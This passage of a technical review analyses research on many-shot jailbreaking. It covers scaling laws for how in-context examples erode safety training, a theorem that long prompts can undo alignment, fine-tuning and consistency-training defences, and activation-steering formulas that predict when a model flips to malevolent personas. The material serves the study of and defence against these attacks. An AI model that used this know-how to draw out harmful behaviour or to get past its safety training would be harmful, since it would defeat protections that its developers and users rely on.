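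Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on six question sets. Two sets covered common knowledge and logic, three covered malevolent personality traits, and the sixth consisted of HarmBench requests. For the HarmBench requests, they measured only the probability of a short opening phrase that signals compliance. They filled each model's context window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens and discarded the last tenth of each curve because many models deteriorated there.

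The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gap in average error comes from one of the 42 combinations of model and question set, Gemma 7B on HarmBench. Both laws did badly on HarmBench, with average errors of 62 and 66 percent. Dividing by the average probability inflates the error when a model rarely complies, but these are still poor fits to the behaviour that matters most for jailbreaking.

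Arora and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they argue that the averaging head proposed by Anil and colleagues must be wrong because it predicts only a plain power law, while laws that level off at both ends fitted the real models slightly better. Two of the three laws that level off have an extra constant for every task, which helps them fit. The averaging argument also predicts a power law only once there are enough examples for the error in the average to be small, so a flat start does not contradict it.

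Arora and colleagues write that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, since other laws fit equally well.

### What training changed in small models

Arora and colleagues next fine-tuned the small models on text from only one of the five processes. This imitates safety training that favours one behaviour over others. They then put examples of the other four processes in the prompt to see whether the models would return to them.

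A small amount of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but had little effect on P+, which measures how well the models had learned each process. Examples in the prompt could then restore a suppressed process, much as in many-shot jailbreaking. With more fine-tuning, P+ for the four disfavoured processes also fell.

Model size mainly affected the priors, which shifted abruptly towards the favoured process once fine-tuning passed a threshold that was higher for larger models. According to the paper's text, knowledge of the disfavoured processes changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, but a caption says that this change was also slower in larger models. In a separate set of runs, every model had the same number of training steps instead of the same amount of computation, which left the small models undertrained and exaggerated the differences between sizes.

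Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, had broader effects. It lowered P+ for all five processes, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two responses, which can widen when both become less likely, as long as the unwanted one falls further. All the laws fitted less well as DPO went on, so their constants also became less informative.

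In these small models, the idea that training changes only the prior holds for light supervised fine-tuning, but not for heavy fine-tuning or DPO. The heaviest fine-tuning used as much data as five passes over the pretraining set. Developers normally fine-tune on far less data relative to pretraining, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may be why ordinary instruction tuning leaves knowledge of unwanted behaviour in place.

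### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Base has only been pretrained, while Instruct has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Instruct had lower priors than Base for unsafe behaviour on HarmBench and on all three personality sets, but with enough examples, the fitted probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum. They conclude that alignment "merely reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour" without reducing how well the model can learn it from examples. This resembles Anthropic's finding that training moved the power law's intercept but not its slope.

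The fitted constants do not support the second half of that conclusion. If only the prior had changed, the efficiency and P+ would be about the same in both versions. The personality sets have two values of P+ because Arora and colleagues fitted the trait and its opposite together.

| Question set | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | P+, Base | P+, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
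| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 |

On the personality questions, efficiency fell by more than half. Instruct did not necessarily learn more slowly, because each example adds E ln(P+ / P-) to the log odds, and the paper does not list P-. If P- were 0.38 for Base and 0.1 for Instruct on Machiavellianism, Instruct would learn faster despite its lower efficiency, because each example would add about 0.15 to its log odds and 0.08 to Base's.

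On HarmBench, the fall in P+ from 0.85 to 0.39 corresponds to a rise in the NLL floor from 0.17 to 0.94. Training may have made Instruct less able to adopt the behaviour completely, or Instruct may comply in different words from the opening phrase used in the test. The results show that a long list of examples could still draw unsafe behaviour from the trained model, but not that training changed only the prior.

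### A theorem about long enough prompts

A year before the many-shot experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used similar reasoning to prove that a prompt can undo alignment under certain conditions. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and give every sentence a behaviour score from -1 to +1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

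- The bad source has a weight q above zero before any prompt.
- Its average score stays at or below some negative number g, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. However much text from the bad source has gone before, its next sentence is on average more likely under the bad source than the good one, by more than a fixed amount d in log probability.

For any small margin m, there is then a prompt of

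[ln(1/q) + ln(1/m) + ln 4] / d

sentences that brings the model's average score below g + m. (Wolf and colleagues use Greek letters for these constants, including alpha for the weight, which is unrelated to the power-law exponent.)

The proof follows the Bayesian argument. Each sentence from the bad source adds more than d to the log odds on average, so some prompt of n sentences must multiply the odds by at least e^(dn). Once the odds are high enough, the model behaves almost exactly like the bad source. As in the law of Arora and colleagues, the prompt length needed grows only logarithmically as the prior on the bad source shrinks.

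Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If a developer samples N responses and returns the best behaved one, an adversarial prompt needs only ln(N)/d more sentences. If d is 5, choosing the best of a thousand responses adds fewer than two sentences. Opening the prompt with instructions to behave well helps more, because the adversarial text needed grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good source, so a user has to write more to overcome them.

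The theorem does not establish that real models meet its assumptions. Any model's output can be divided mathematically into two sources, but the theorem makes the more demanding assumption that one of them behaves badly after every possible prompt and always remains distinguishable from the other. If training removed a behaviour completely, q would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and an attacker might not be able to find it or fit it in the context window. The guarantee covers the next sentence, not a long set of harmful instructions, and it applies to a model with no separate filter on its inputs or outputs.

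Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show an undesirable trait and used the copy's text as prompts for the original. For disagreeable behaviour, their estimates of q and d implied a turning point after about three sentences, close to where the original's replies turned. This is good evidence that such text can shift a safety-trained model quickly, but weaker evidence that the model contains a separate bad source, since the fine-tuned copy is a different model.

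They also estimated d for Llama 2 without safety training and found it was about five times smaller. Their tentative explanation is that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Because d divides the whole formula, the second effect would cancel some of the protection from the first.

### A curve that falls too fast

The Bayesian law has the wrong shape to explain a power law directly. Once the malevolent explanation is well ahead, the weight left on the ordinary one is approximately

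[(1 - q) / q] × (P- / P+)^(En)

which shrinks exponentially. In the worked example, it halves with every ten examples, and so does the distance between the NLL and its floor. With a prior of one in a thousand, going from 150 examples to 160 is enough to halve that distance. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, it would take 600. On log-log axes, the Bayesian curve is flat, then drops steeply, then is flat again, whereas Anil and colleagues found straight lines.

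The exponential comes from choosing among a short list of fixed tasks. A Bayesian learner that estimates a continuous quantity, such as the bias of a coin, improves much more slowly, roughly as 1/n. A power law is therefore not evidence against Bayesian learning in general.

Both kinds of learning can happen in one prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that transformers trained on several families of tasks needed only a few examples to identify the right family. The remaining error came from still having to learn the particular task within that family. The experiment did not involve jailbreaks, but a model in a many-shot jailbreak might likewise recognise the persona quickly and then take hundreds of examples to learn its style and wording.

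*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead models evidence as growing more slowly than the number of shots, following a derivation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025).

### Power laws from averages

A power law can also come from averaging many curves that are not power laws. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in a related setting, where a model attempts the same problem repeatedly and succeeds if any attempt does.

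Earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k. This is puzzling because if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall on individual problems. Their data came from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from jailbreaking tests of several 2024 models, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests.

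The average failure rate falls slowly because p varies so much between problems. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 - p)^k over p, which is 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts it is still 1 percent, although a problem with p at 0.5 has practically no chance of remaining unsolved by then. Easy problems are solved early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones, and the average falls more and more slowly. When the failure rate is low, minus the logarithm of the success rate is almost equal to it, and so follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

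More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b-1), the exponent is b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. Exponents for the jailbreaking data ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. The curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, fell faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the limit on attempts and there was no long tail of very hard ones.

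Schaeffer and colleagues did not study examples in a prompt. Each of their attempts starts afresh, while the examples in a many-shot prompt accumulate, so applying their explanation to shots is an inference. The mathematics does carry over. Suppose the NLL for each request approaches its floor as e^(-rn), with a rate r that differs between requests. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance from the floor is

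(1 - e^(-n)) / n

which is very close to 1/n after a handful of examples. Every request follows an exponential, as the Bayesian law predicts, yet the average follows a power law. Other spreads of r would give other exponents.

If this is what happens in many-shot jailbreaking, the exponent depends on the mix of requests in the test as well as on the model. An unchanged exponent in averaged data would also not prove that safety training had left the speed of learning unchanged. Suppose training made a model learn ten times more slowly on every request, so that r ranged from 0 to 0.1. For large n, the average distance would rise from 1/n to 10/n. On log-log axes, the line would move up but keep its slope, even though the model would need ten times as many examples for each request.

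Plotting each request separately would help show whether averaging produces the power law. If it does, the individual curves should approach their floors exponentially, at widely different rates, and the power law should disappear in a test restricted to requests with similar rates. If each curve is itself a power law, the cause must lie in how the model learns from the examples. Anil and colleagues' curves average over many questions, so they are compatible with both explanations.

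## Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 until the slope flattened

Anil and colleagues doubted that more of the same fine-tuning would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but left open whether a different kind might. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery tried a different kind in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, using only about 4,000 training examples. Afterwards, the curve for harmful answers was much flatter, and level in many of their tests. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's experiments.

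The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the "original" model in these comparisons already had ordinary safety training.

### Removing the role markers

A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the developer. In the training data, the assistant's messages are mostly well behaved, while the user's can contain anything. A many-shot prompt exploits this by presenting invented exchanges as the assistant's past behaviour.

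Input sanitization strips the special markers from whatever a user submits, so the model receives the whole list of exchanges as part of one user message. This can weaken the attack but not remove it, because ordinary words can still show who is supposed to be speaking, and so the pattern in the list survives. Sanitization also works only where a company controls the software around the model. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave it out. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects remain unless further fine-tuning undoes them.

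### The training examples

The attacks in the training set showed two kinds of misbehaviour, answering harmful questions and insulting the user. For each list length, Ackerman and Panickssery picked 24 final questions and put a random list of other question-answer pairs before each one. The lists had 8 to 49 pairs for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults. If they used every length in those ranges, they made 2,400 attacks. Half had the standard role markers and half imitated sanitized input.

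Every attack ended with a proper reply, either a refusal or a polite answer. The loss covered only this final reply. If it had covered the whole list, training would also have made its harmful answers more likely.

The rest of the training set contained ordinary conversations and a few tasks in which the model had to work out a rule from examples to continue a number sequence. Without these tasks, the model could have reduced its loss by ignoring every list of examples.

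This was a small amount of training. The 4,000 examples had at most 8,192 tokens each, so they totaled no more than 33 million tokens, about 3 percent of what Anthropic used in its targeted supervised experiment.

### Likelihoods and judged replies

Two of the four test sets contained new questions from the same sources as the training attacks, and the other two contained harmful questions from different sources. For 100 final questions in each set, the researchers measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a fixed bad answer after 0 to 48 examples and fitted a straight line to the results.

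The original model's NLL fell in all four sets as examples were added. Sanitization alone made this decline significantly flatter. Fine-tuning flattened it further and often left no slope. The two defences together worked best, giving flat lines and higher NLLs.

A higher NLL could mean only that the model words its answers differently, and Anthropic's results had this weakness. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore also had the models write replies to the longest attacks, which contained 48 examples in three sets and 28 in the fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The original model was highly susceptible, and fine-tuning nearly eliminated the inappropriate replies. Sanitization alone eliminated them in three of the four sets.

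The insults were probably the exception. Sanitization made no clear difference there, even to much shorter attacks. The table gives the percentage of replies judged appropriate after only four examples, averaged over the two judges.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions from a new source | 97 | 92.5 |
| The same, sanitized | 99.5 | 100 |
| Insults | 58 | 98 |
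| Insults, sanitized | 54.5 | 97 |

The original model answered 98 percent of the insult questions properly with no examples, but four examples were enough to make it misbehave about 40 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model's slightly lower score in the first row could be due to chance.

These tests would miss occasional failures. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each question got a single reply. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of starting a harmful answer and otherwise refused, the tests would record only the refusal. Someone who could send the same prompt many times would eventually get the harmful answer.

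The original model's poor performance is surprising, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that Llama 3.1 resisted attacks with up to 256 examples. Meta's protection may have depended on its final requests being unrelated to the examples, whereas here both came from the same set.

### What the model could still do

Ackerman and Panickssery used a parity task to check that the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples. Each example consisted of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 labels, each "odds" or "evens", and the prompt gave no instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

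The parity result is good evidence that fine-tuning did not simply disable in-context learning. But the training set included number sequences in a similar format, so parity was a fairly easy test. The result is weak evidence about whether the model can still pick up a writing style or an unusual but harmless persona from examples, which would be closer to what it was trained to resist.

Fine-tuning also made the model's refusals more accurate. The researchers tested this on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive caution, using a sample of 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look suspicious. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones.

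On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score answers to open-ended questions in two-turn conversations, the fine-tuned model averaged 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.33 to a loss of 0.57, so the test can't rule out a modest decline.

Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on long, harmless conversations, where the two judges preferred the original model's replies in 52 to 59 percent of side-by-side comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23 percent. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce these differences. For refusals, the judges preferred the fine-tuned model's replies because they addressed the particular request, while the original gave a stock phrase.

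The researchers had less success changing a model's internal activations directly. They added vectors intended to affect whether the model treated text as its own or the user's. Weak vectors had no effect, and stronger ones disrupted both the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning, as one would expect if the two share a mechanism. Fine-tuning seems to have left that mechanism in place and taught the model when not to use it.

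### A projected failure at 256 examples

Fine-tuning can reduce the slope without flattening it completely. For one set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks begin at an NLL of about 1.0. They extended the fine-tuned model's line and found that it would reach this value at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Meta lists a window of 128k tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier Llama 3 8B had an 8k window, according to Gradient, a company that released an extended version of it. A 32,000-token attack would fit easily in the window Meta specifies, and so would an attack with about 1,000 examples at 125 tokens each. Researchers could therefore test the projected failure directly.

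The figure of 256 examples is very sensitive to the slope because it is 5.3 times the longest attack tested. If the true exponent were half the fitted one, the attack would have to be 5.3 squared, or 28, times as long as the longest tested. That is nearly 1,400 examples, too many even for the 128k window. If the exponent were twice the fitted one, about 110 examples would be enough. If the curve had a floor above 1.0, no number of examples would be enough.

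The threshold of 1.0 is also doubtful. The researchers placed it between two cases, both using the original model. With sanitized input and 48 examples, the model behaved almost perfectly. With four unsanitized examples, it replied appropriately 94 percent of the time, and the researchers took this as the point where jailbreaks begin. However, the two judges had approved only 95 and 92 percent of the model's replies when there were no examples. The failures at four examples may therefore have had nothing to do with the examples. If so, jailbreaks begin at a lower NLL, and the attack would need more than 256 examples.

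A threshold from the original model may not suit the fine-tuned one either. An NLL of 1.0 for answers several sentences long must be an average per token, because a total of 1.0 would mean the model had a 37 percent chance of producing that exact wording. This average can stay low even when the model has learned to refuse. If training lowers the probability of the first token of a 100-token harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001, the model will almost always say something else, but the average NLL will rise by only 0.06.

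Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve could begin to fall faster beyond the lengths they tested. They think this is unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope with hundreds of examples. But Anil and colleagues tested models that had not been through this training, so their result offers limited reassurance. A model trained to resist lists of up to 65 examples might behave quite differently on a list of 300.

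### Why Anthropic's slope did not move

The two training experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Anthropic, targeted supervised training | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per attack in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 49, or 8 to 65 |
| Longest attack tested | 30 | 48 |
| Amount of training | 1,073 million tokens | at most 33 million tokens |
| NLL of an answer | total over its tokens | average per token |
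| Line for harmful answers | higher, slope largely unchanged | flatter, often level |

The Llama model had far less training, so more training can't be the explanation. Nor can the method of calculating NLL. When answers are the same length, the method affects only the height of the line. When they differ in length, the two methods weight them differently, which could change the slope somewhat. But each team kept to one method before and after training, so the choice of method would not by itself make the slope change with training.

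How the researchers fitted the line matters more. A straight line on log-log axes has no floor, so its slope depends on all three constants in C n^(-alpha) + K. The following values are invented. They start from C = 1, alpha = 0.3 and K = 0.5, with the slope taken between 2 and 48 examples.

| | NLL at 2 examples | NLL at 48 | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
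| C raised to 3 | 2.94 | 1.44 | 0.22 |
| K raised to 2.5 | 3.31 | 2.81 | 0.05 |
| Alpha lowered to 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 0.06 |

Raising C makes the line steeper, so a higher C alone can't explain the flattening on Llama. Either the exponent fell or the floor rose, and the reported results don't show which.

The results still conflict on what training did, and attack length is an obvious possible explanation. Anthropic tested longer attacks than it trained on, but that can't be the only reason, because its slope stayed the same even below ten examples. Longer training attacks may also have helped because training changes a model most when the model gets the reply wrong. A safety-trained model often resists ten examples without further training. Lists of 40 or 50 would have made the Llama model fail more often and given training more to correct.

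Ackerman and Panickssery instead believe that the slope fell because half of their attacks imitated sanitized input. They write that without these attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Variety in the format does seem to matter. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), training a model against one kind of false role marking transferred little or not at all to another. But like attack length, format variety does not explain why Anthropic's slope also stayed the same on attacks much like those in its training data.

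Model size could matter too. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model was bad at working out who was speaking without the standard markers, which would make sanitization look more effective than it is. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that changing the markers did not change the slope and, if anything, made the attack more effective. Sanitization will therefore probably help less on a large model than the Llama results suggest. It is unknown whether fine-tuning would also help less, although Ackerman and Panickssery expect its advantage over sanitization to grow with model size.

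Attack length, format and model changed together, so the published data can't separate their effects. A developer could separate the first two by training the same Llama model on attacks of 1 to 10 examples, with and without the altered formats. Repeating the full training on the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 would show whether the result depends on size.

### Training for consistency

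More recent work trains models to give the same reply however a request is presented. In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, the developer first records the model's reply y to a plain request. The developer then adds misleading material to the request in various ways and trains the model to give the same reply to each altered prompt x. The loss is

minus the sum of log p(y | x) over the altered prompts

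which is the NLL of the original reply, added up over all the alterations. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also describes a version that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared matching replies with matching activations. Matching replies protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

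The method would suit many-shot jailbreaking well in principle. The plain request would be the final question alone, and the altered prompts would put lists of harmful examples before it. If training succeeded completely, the model would be equally likely to refuse after any number of examples within the range covered in training. Because the target replies come from the model itself, the method might also avoid the change of style that Ackerman and Panickssery saw. But a developer would have to apply it selectively, since a model that answered every question as though it had seen no examples could not learn from its prompt.

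These studies give less information about slopes. For example, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares methods by jailbreak success rate on five models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes an attack that often gets stronger with more examples.

Consistency training also depends on the model's existing replies being good. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites evidence that this training can worsen existing misalignment. If a model already complies with some harmful requests when asked plainly, training it to be consistent could teach it to comply with them every time.

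## Predicting the number of examples at which behaviour flips

A developer can also influence a model without further training by changing its internal activations while it runs. Ackerman and Panickssery had little success with this as a defence. It is more useful for research, because experimenters can use it to vary how likely a model is to show a behaviour before it sees any examples.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and co-authors (November 2025, revised March 2026), combines the effects of examples and of changes to a model's activations in one formula. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes before the model is more likely than not to show a behaviour.

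### Steering a model from inside

Each layer of a model represents every token as a vector. Activation steering adds another vector to this representation, usually at one layer. To find a vector for a persona, the researchers recorded the model's activations on questions with answers that fit the persona and on questions with answers that did not. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They multiplied it by a strength, m, which is positive to push the model towards the persona and negative to push it away.

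They argue that steering shifts the log odds of the persona by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Suppose the log odds depend linearly on the dot product of the activations with some direction d. Adding m times d to the activations then changes that dot product by m times the squared length of d, regardless of the prompt.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result by analysing the model's output probabilities. In its simplified setting, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(m M(z)), where M(z) measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. Steering therefore multiplies the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by exp(m [M(yes) - M(no)]), so the logarithm of the ratio changes in proportion to m.

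### The tipping point

The full law is

log odds = a m + b + gamma N^(1 - alpha)

where N is the number of shots. The odds are the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other answer, so log odds of zero mean an even chance. The constant b gives the log odds with no examples and no steering, and it is negative for behaviour that training has made unlikely. The other constants describe how strongly the vector acts (a), how much evidence the examples provide (gamma) and how quickly further examples lose their value (alpha). If alpha is zero, every example adds the same amount, as in the simplest Bayesian update.

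At the tipping point, N*, the log odds are zero:

a m + b + gamma N*^(1 - alpha) = 0

Moving the first two terms to the other side and dividing by gamma gives

N*^(1 - alpha) = -(a m + b) / gamma

and so

N* = [-(a m + b) / gamma]^(1/(1 - alpha))

The formula applies only if a m + b is negative. Otherwise, the model already has at least a 50% chance of showing the behaviour without any examples.

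For example, with the invented constants b = -5, gamma = 0.5, alpha = 0.5 and a = 2, N* is (5/0.5)^2 = 100 examples without steering. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 reduces N* to 36, and steering away from it with m = -1 raises N* to 196.

If training doubles the initial log odds against the persona, from -5 to -10, N* rises from 100 to 400. (Doubling the log odds squares the odds, which go from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 22,000.) In general, doubling the initial log odds multiplies N* by 2^(1/(1 - alpha)), which is four when alpha is 0.5. Under this law, a lower starting point or negative steering only delays the flip, because neither can make N* infinite.

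### The same letter with a different meaning

A higher value of this alpha means that evidence builds up more slowly. It is different from the alpha in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) law, where a higher value means that the model learns faster from examples. The table shows how many times more examples an attack needs when the constant that training affects doubles, assuming the NLL law has no floor.

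| Alpha | NLL law, C doubled | Belief-dynamics law, initial log odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 16 |

The two laws agree at 0.5 only because 1/alpha and 1/(1 - alpha) happen to be equal there.

### Why evidence might grow more slowly than the examples

If examples are equally informative, an ideal Bayesian learner choosing between two fixed personas would gain evidence in proportion to the number of examples. The law's slower growth in evidence comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where N is the number of training updates, not shots. That paper studied small transformers as they moved during training between a strategy that works on new tasks and one that memorises the tasks already seen.

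The paper argues that neural networks use data less efficiently than an ideal learner, so N updates are equivalent to a smaller "effective" number of ideal updates. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as n^(-alpha) after n updates. Summing this excess over N updates gives roughly N^(1 - alpha)/(1 - alpha), which the paper takes as proportional to the effective number. With alpha at 0.5, the sum is about 19 after 100 updates and 39 after 400, so four times the data gives about twice the effective number of updates.

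The paper suggested that its results might also explain sudden changes of behaviour in many-shot prompts, but left this to future work. The belief-dynamics paper took this up by assuming that the NLL of each successive example follows a power law. It fitted alpha freely to its data, so the fitted value doesn't have to match any measured NLL exponent.

The result also contradicts the assumption behind it. Well past the tipping point, the NLL approaches its floor (here zero) faster than any power law, as it does under the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues. In the example where N* = 100, the NLL drops from 0.69 at 100 shots to 0.0067 at 400.

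Separate evidence suggests that models underuse what they have read. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed nine open models a record of coin tosses, added new tosses and measured how far the models' predictions moved. An ideal observer would give a record of 64 tosses as much weight as 64 new ones, but these models gave it the weight of only 20 to 53. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the same record the weight of 58 to 67 new tosses. If this carries over to personas, models that reason before answering might need fewer examples to flip.

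However, models can underuse examples in other ways. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found that models systematically discount earlier evidence, and fitted each model with a stable discount factor. If each new example reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 5 percent, their total weight could never exceed that of 20 undiscounted examples (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + ... = 20). A model with a strong enough prior would then never flip. Over a short range of shots, this total would be hard to distinguish from N^(1 - alpha), which grows without limit.

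### A smooth change that looks sudden

To turn log odds into a probability, one uses the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-log odds))

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at an even chance. The table continues the unsteered example.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -5 | 0.7% |
| 25 | -2.5 | 7.6% |
| 64 | -1 | 27% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
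| 144 | 1 | 73% |
| 225 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 400 | 5 | 99.3% |

The first 25 examples and the next 75 each add 2.5 to the log odds, but the first 25 raise the probability by only 7 percentage points, while the next 75 raise it by 42. This is because a small change in the log odds has almost 40 times as much effect on the probability at 100 examples as it does at the start, not because anything special happens inside the model at 100. Charts with a logarithmic axis for the number of examples make the jump look even sharper, since each doubling adds more to the log odds than the previous one.

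A dangerous behaviour is also a concern well before its probability reaches 50 percent. In the example where b is -10, the tipping point is 400 examples, but the probability reaches 1 percent at about 117.

### How well the predictions held up

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, as in the original persona experiments. The other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always answering "yes".

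The researchers tested 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, at each steering strength. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random lists of examples. They fitted the law's four constants to averages from 29 strengths, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths. The table gives the correlation between these predictions and the measured values.

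| Test | Behaviour | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits the model already favoured | 0.87 | not reported |
| Swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |

In the last test, the model had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples switched the meanings of the three labels. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. The law fit the results well, which suggests that it isn't limited to personas or to questions with two possible answers, although it still treats the choice as one between the normal labelling and the switched one.

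These are impressive results for a formula with four constants, but a high correlation does not guarantee accurate predictions. If every predicted tipping point were twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. The many settings in which the probability was close to 0 or 1 also raise the behaviour scores, because even a rough guess would predict them well.

More importantly for safety testing, the researchers held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples. When they predicted behaviour at a new strength, they had already fitted the law to results for up to 128 examples at other strengths. A developer usually needs to predict behaviour on a long prompt from results on shorter ones. If tests show that 25 examples bring the log odds halfway from their starting value to zero, the forecast for N* is 25 × 2^(1/(1 - alpha)). This gives 79 examples if alpha is 0.4 and 141 if it is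 0.6, so a modest error in alpha can change the forecast substantially.

Most of the models were small, with the partial exception of Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. The law also fits averages better than individual results. Averaging over questions that flip at different speeds could itself produce the slow growth of evidence, as it could the power law in NLL.

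### Does steering really change the prior?

Steering followed the law only within a limited range, which for Llama-3.1-8B was roughly -3 to 3 for the three malevolent personas and -1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that range, the model's answers drifted towards chance, even after many examples. A developer who steered hard against a malevolent persona could therefore end up with a model that gives the malevolent answer half the time. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that these models may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that the method used failed to find a good vector.

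Steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors from a single question, after the researchers made the vectors equal in length. The opposite might be expected if examples and steering change the same underlying belief, and the paper does not explain the result.

Experiments by Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to treating steering as a change of prior. They steered models to make the prediction that a record of coin tosses would have produced, then added 16 new tosses. In both 8-billion-parameter models, the new tosses undid the effect of steering, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. If steering had shifted the log odds by a fixed amount, that shift should have remained, with the new evidence added to it. The effect did persist in a model with a different design, and estimating a coin's bias differs from choosing between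 personas. Still, "a change of prior" may describe steering's effect on the next answer better than its effect on later learning.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used the same law to study what determines the prior without steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid or a ring, and measured how often it predicted a valid next step. They set b to a shared constant minus a penalty for the structure's complexity (96 bits for the grid, 64 for the ring). The fitted penalty was positive, so the grid had a lower prior. But with only two structures, any other difference between them could explain this result. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude from further experiments on the model's activations that it both infers the overall structure and copies steps it has seen. A good fit to a Bayesian formula therefore doesn't rule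 out simple copying as part of the mechanism.

### Stories and images

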